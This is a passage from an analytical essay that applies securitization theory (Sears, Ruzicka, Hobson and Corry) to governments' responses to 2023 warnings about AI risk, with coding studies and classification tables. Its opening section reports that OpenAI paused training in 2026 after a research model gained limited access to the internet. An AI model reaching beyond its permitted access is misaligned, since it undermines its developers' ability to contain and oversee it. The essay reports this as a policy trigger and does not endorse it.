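In September 2026, OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including tests that models would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little sign of consensus among lawmakers and noted that Trump still opposed regulation.

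OpenAI also paused some of its own work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause in some training the month before. The 2023 letter had called for a much larger pause, by every leading developer at once. Because a company is free to stop its own work, these pauses suspended no one's rights. They followed specific failures, which are enough to explain them without the 2023 letter.

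By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would go further than anything the United States adopted after the 2023 warnings. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three had become law. If one does, it will resemble medicine licensing, but it will also meet part of Floyd's standard if Congress would not have accepted it without the threat.

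Senator Bernie Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This is an almost textbook securitizing move because it pairs an emergency with a drastic remedy, but a senator's declaration has no legal force.

The administration's practice may matter more than these proposals. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise Trump's current approach. If developers do wait for government approval before releasing a model, officials are exercising a power that the June order explicitly declined to create. That would come closer to suspending the normal rules than anything Biden did, though the stated reason would still be national security.

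## Success, failure or risk management: how scholars classify 2023

By the end of 2023, governments had responded to warnings about AI with tests, reports and advisory panels, but none had paused training or admitted foreign inspectors. Observers disagree about whether to call this response a success, a failure or risk management.

Some thought the warnings had worked. Castro complained that so many governments had legitimized the existential framing by signing the Bletchley Declaration, and CSIS wrote that the summit had brought long-term risks "to the forefront of the AI safety discussion". A scholar who looks for extraordinary action will see a failed macrosecuritization. The new testing institutes look more like riskification, since their staff manage a possible source of harm over many years. Much of what governments did was ordinary politicization, in which they weighed safety against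 growth and trade as they would for any industry.

### Why Sears expected such warnings to fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, developed the fullest theory of failure in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023). He died in a fire in Montreal on 16 March 2023, six days before the Future of Life Institute published its letter. His case study of AI begins in 2014 and was finished before the events of 2023, so those events can be used to test his theory.

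Sears started by distinguishing two ways to present the same danger. A speaker can say that a technology threatens humanity and ask states to restrain themselves together, or can say that a rival with the technology threatens the nation and ask for military strength (national securitization). No world authority can choose between these for everyone, so in practice the great powers do. They may act if they agree that humanity is in danger, but national securitization prevails if they fear each other more than the technology.

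The other two cases Sears studied in detail were the effort to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s and the talks that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. He looked at several others in less detail. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge colleague, lists some of his results. Sears thought the great powers had agreed to treat nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats to humanity. He thought they had not reached such an agreement in the cases of international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI.

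Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Counting it as a success means judging agreements by whether governments made them rather than whether they kept them. This distinction matters for the Bletchley Declaration because its promises are too vague for a government to break.

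Sears's definition of failure is also difficult to apply without deciding whether the danger is real, a question securitization theorists normally leave aside. He held that macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce the danger. A critic who considers extinction by AI a fantasy would say that governments did enough in 2023.

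### What the theory predicts for 2023

Sears named three conditions that determine whether the great powers think first of humanity or of the nation: the stability of the distribution of power, the influence and interests of domestic groups, and leaders' beliefs about threats.

The distribution of power in 2023 made failure more likely. Governments have more reason to fear a rival when the ranking of states is changing, and the United States and China both expected AI to help decide which country would lead. The United States tightened its export controls on chips two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and China had already complained of "exclusive small clubs". Belfield notes that Sears defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, and that Sears counted only the United States, Russia and China. By that definition, consensus among the great powers would have needed Russia's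 agreement, but Russia was absent from Bletchley and had told the UN Security Council that the link between AI and threats to peace was artificial.

Domestic groups are harder to assess. In the 1940s, scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy lost to people who wanted a national arsenal. The AI scientists of 2023 had better allies, since the heads of three leading companies signed their statement and could talk to a prime minister. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a forum post, quotes the account of their May meeting, which lists "existential threats" after disinformation and national security. But those executives also wanted to keep building AI. A government that listened to them would probably repeat the warning and avoid a pause, as Sunak's did.

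The same person can also make both kinds of claim. Dan Hendrycks organised the extinction statement in 2023. Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presented advanced AI as a national security matter that could "rupture the balance of power". His co-author Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president on competing with China. The paper still warned of catastrophe, but it addressed governments as rivals who had to manage one another.

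Leaders' beliefs are the hardest condition to observe. Just before the summit, Sunak wrote in The Irish Times (2023) that "we don't have a shared understanding of the risks we face", and that countries could not work together without one. He called loss of control the least likely danger, Harris spoke of people misusing weapons, and Chinese officials gave equal space to trade. None of them said publicly that AI worried them more than their rivals did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still called loss of control in an arms race "less familiar" than the other risks and urged policymakers to recognise it.

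Under these conditions, Sears would have expected the great powers to agree on some alarming language but accept no restraints, which is roughly what happened at Bletchley.

### Was rivalry the reason?

Predicting failure is a weak test, because attempts to frame a danger as a threat to all of humanity usually fail. Of the eight attempts that Belfield mentions, Sears counted five as failures. Governments that trust one another provide a more informative test. If rivalry was the main obstacle, these governments should have gone further when they met without China.

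The G7's code of conduct was voluntary. In 2024, without China, the ministers at the Seoul summit described loss of control more exactly than the Bletchley Declaration had, as Sears's theory would suggest, but they accepted no binding limit on AI either. Sunak said he was waiting because nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write good laws, though a defender of Sears could answer that America's allies also feared falling behind China.

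Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, explain such failures differently. They are stricter than Sears and say that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. From debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and climate change between 1987 and 1992, they conclude that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or roughly, to treat them as permanent. An official who thinks this way will set up a process rather than declare an emergency. The governments at Bletchley did resolve to "sustain" a dialogue and meet again, but negotiations that lead to successful treaties also start that way.

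*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on doubt. When the United States built the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered all humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the paper, suggests that the same may be true of AI. This fits 2023 well, when Hinton and Bengio feared extinction and LeCun did not. Such disagreement could lead a government to hold back from extraordinary measures even if it had no rivals.

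The ozone hole, which Sears counted as at least a partial success, also suggests that doubt about the danger matters. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals in 1987, yet both signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Scientists could measure the damage, and industry could replace the chemicals. In 2023 nobody could measure the danger from advanced AI, and the companies had no substitute for their product. Because rivalry and doubt were both present in 2023, scholars cannot tell from that year alone which mattered more.

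### How an audience refuses

Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, complains that scholars have studied almost nothing but successes. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde encouraged this in their 1998 book by writing that analysts are mainly interested in cases that work. A researcher who looks only at successes can't know whether the same causes were present in failures. For example, a speaker's fame may seem to explain why a warning succeeded, even if audiences ignored warnings from other famous speakers.

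One of the few studies of failure, on an incident between Norway and Russia, attributes the failure to the speakers' lack of social capital, or standing. Ruzicka doubted that this could explain failures in general. The events of 2023 support him, because the speakers included Turing Award winners, company heads, a prime minister and the UN Secretary-General.

Ruzicka also describes several ways to turn down a securitizing move, and people used all of them on AI:

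- **It is not a security issue.** Russia's representative came close to this at the Security Council.
- **The real security issue is something else.** China pointed to technological hegemony. Trump later pointed to the danger of losing to China.
- **Other security issues come first.** Many critics of the extinction statement said this about harm that AI was already doing.
- **The speaker is not to be trusted.** Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco companies is an example.

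The second reply is also a securitizing move, so a warning about a threat to humanity can fail while one about a rival succeeds. The American chip controls are the clearest example from 2023. A scholar who studied only successful moves would include the chip controls and leave out the pause letter.

### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified the language of the warnings but did not examine whether audiences accepted them. They chose 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

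Their counts support an association between risk language and ordinary regulation. Passages coded "risk" overlapped with "regulation" 66 times, compared with seven times for "threat". "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, so frequency explains only part of the difference.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI show the contrast best.

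| Share of all coded passages in the document | Executive order, 2023 | Commission report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

"Risk" made up another 42.24% of the codings in the order. The commission referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission securitized AI as a threat, with China as the adversary, and that the White House treated it mainly as a risk. Both documents describe a danger to the nation, so neither is an example of macrosecuritization.

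The difference may reflect the two bodies' roles as much as their views of AI. Congress had asked the commission about national security, whereas an executive order instructs departments, many of which have regulatory duties. The commission also wrote three years before ChatGPT was released. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the president's party explains the pattern, since most of the threat language came from Trump's first term, but found the evidence inconclusive.

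They found macrosecuritization mostly among scientists. They classify the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement as threat-based because it named extinction and compared AI with nuclear war. They classify the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as risk-based. The signers of those statements also feared for humanity's existence, but they wrote about governance and, on this reading, did not invoke extraordinary measures.

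These two labels fit the language of the statements better than the requests, and a scholar who sorted the statements by the measures requested would nearly swap the labels. The signers of the extinction statement asked only for "a global priority", and they wrote of "mitigating the risk", the vocabulary of risk management. The scientists who met near Oxford in October 2023 wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability and shut down any that crossed a red line. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that having governments register, monitor and control all such models would probably require securitization first.

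### Three meanings of "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their sources included the AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To measure how closely two terms x and y go together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

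NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result is 0 if the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only appear together.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links to others | "High risk" | "Risk" | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
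| Terms closest to "safety", with NPMI | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| What officials govern, according to Guo and Zhang | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | A service that must not disturb social order |

Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability". They mean that the three governments use the same words for different things, so even officials who sincerely want to cooperate will fail. If they are right, the Bletchley Declaration was less of an agreement than it looked, because each government endorsed "safety" in its own sense. The Chinese draft standard of October 2023, which put censorship and discrimination under *anquan*, supports their argument.

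The evidence is uneven, however. In the European texts, "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" appear in 15 windows each. A single use of a word is counted in 15 windows as a 15-word window slides past it, so the American result seems to depend on one use of each word. The Chinese link between *anquan* and "stability" depends on about nine uses.

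Averages can also hide a shared worry. Biden's order, the Chinese Initiative and a recital of the AI Act all deal with keeping AI under human control. The three governments mentioned this worry rarely, so it has little effect on a network built from thousands of windows.

Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry cannot explain the fragmentation, because governments that are governing different things are not competing over the same thing. This does not follow, because the United States and China disagreed about what "safety" meant in October 2023 but still wanted the same Nvidia chips.

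### What word counts cannot show

Neither study can show whether anyone accepted the warnings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would have had to label the extinction statement the same way even if every government had ignored it. Guo and Zhang studied what governments wrote, which is more direct evidence of acceptance, but they acknowledge that officials may not enforce the policies as written.

Counting words can also understate how much a word mattered to the people who wrote a text. "Catastrophic" appears only once in the Bletchley Declaration, but negotiators kept it while cutting other alarming language, which a researcher can see only by reading the earlier draft.

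Speeches that reject a security framing also use many security words. Brazil's ambassador asked the Security Council not to "overly securitize" AI, and simply counting such words would put his speech in the same category as the ones he was arguing against. Human coders can avoid this mistake, but they still have to infer belief from words that diplomats chose for other reasons. Decisions that require a government to give something up, such as limiting its own companies, would be better evidence of acceptance.

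### Acting in humanity's name

Sears saw failed macrosecuritization as a danger to humanity, while Hobson and Corry worried more about what success might bring. They finished their reply to him in August 2023, after Sunak had discussed existential risks with the company heads but before the summit.

Hobson and Corry begin with the origins of the language of security. From about 1940, and especially in the United States, governments replaced ministries of war with institutions for "national security". People learned to link security with sovereignty, secrecy and exceptional powers. Sears assumed that the same logic could protect humanity instead of a nation. Hobson and Corry reply that using the language may also bring back the old practices. Somebody has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and which exceptions to allow, and whoever decides gains something like a sovereign's power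 over everyone else. Since no world government exists, that role would probably fall to states and experts who are already powerful. Hobson and Corry fear "a global security elite" that extends the existing hierarchy.

Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could let a few people destroy civilization. In their view, its logic leads to global surveillance and police who act before anyone has done harm.

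Sears took some of this criticism seriously. Belfield quotes a 2020 message in which Sears asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference". Sears wanted a "truly global discussion" of which threats to prioritize. The Bletchley meeting of 28 governments and invited companies fell short of that.

No such elite gained emergency powers in 2023. The chip controls, the year's most forceful measure, served one country's security and needed no appeal to humanity. The pause would first have limited a handful of the world's richest companies, so it is hard to describe as an extension of their power. The criticism applies better to enforcement, because a lasting ban would need someone to monitor large data centres in every country, and governments would have to decide who. China and Brazil had told the Security Council that they did not want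 a small group to make such decisions.

Hobson and Corry discuss whether macrosecuritization is desirable, which doesn't settle whether it happened. But a reader persuaded by them might be relieved by what Sears called "failure", a word he used to mean that humanity stayed in danger.

### Different audiences, different verdicts

The table gives the label that best fits the main moves of 2023, judged by both their language and the measures attached to them.

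| Move | Danger described | Measure requested or taken | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Loss of control of civilization | Six-month pause, by moratorium if necessary | Failed macrosecuritization |
| Extinction statement, May | Extinction | "A global priority" | Macrosecuritizing move without a measure |
| Guterres at the Security Council, July | Misuse; existential risk, according to AI's makers | New UN entity; ban on some weapons | Riskification |
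| American voluntary commitments, July | Threats to safety, security and trust | Promises by companies | Ordinary politicization |
| American chip controls, October | China's armed forces | Severe limits on exports | National securitization |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October | Unpredictable risks; unequal access | Testing by risk level; equal rights to develop AI | Riskification, with politicization of trade |
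| Sunak's speech, October | Misuse; extinction in extreme cases | Testing institute and expert panel | Riskification |
| Biden's executive order, October | Risks to national security and the public | Reports on the largest models | Riskification, with the nation as referent object |
| Oxford scientists' statement, October | Existential risk within decades | Registration, red lines and shutdowns | Failed macrosecuritization in risk language |
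| Harris's speech, November | A "full spectrum" of harms | New institute and rules for government use | Riskification and politicization |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | "Catastrophic" harm | Research and cooperation | Riskification |

Most of the governments' moves count as riskification, and the two clearest failures were attempts by scientists and campaigners to get compulsory limits. Scholars disagree about whether riskification is a form of securitization, and the answer determines whether those governments went part of the way to securitizing AI or did something else.

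The verdict on the warnings as a whole also depends on whose acceptance matters and what that audience has to do.

| Audience | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists and executives | They endorse the claim | Success, though many of the audience were also speakers |
| American public | Most people agree with the extinction statement | Success, with 59% in June 2023 |
| American public | People treat AI as a leading political issue | Failure |
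| UN Security Council | Members declare a threat to peace | None, because nobody asked them to |
| Governments at Bletchley | They accept a threat to humanity's survival | Partial, since they accepted "catastrophic" harm |
| British government | It changes its behaviour and cites the threat, as Floyd requires | Success |
| Any government | It adopts extraordinary measures for humanity's sake | Failure |
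| Great powers | They do enough to reduce the danger, as Sears requires | Failure, if the danger is real |

By the stricter test that Trippenbach and colleagues apply to the public, sustained mobilisation, the warnings also failed.

These tests suit some warnings better than others. For the pause letter, the "enabling audience", whose consent would have allowed someone to act, was the few companies training the largest models and, if they refused, the governments that could compel them, above all the American one. The companies and governments both declined, so "failure" is the right word. The British testing institute needed only public money and the developers' permission, and Sunak obtained both. The extinction statement is harder to classify because its signers proposed no measure for an audience to accept or refuse.
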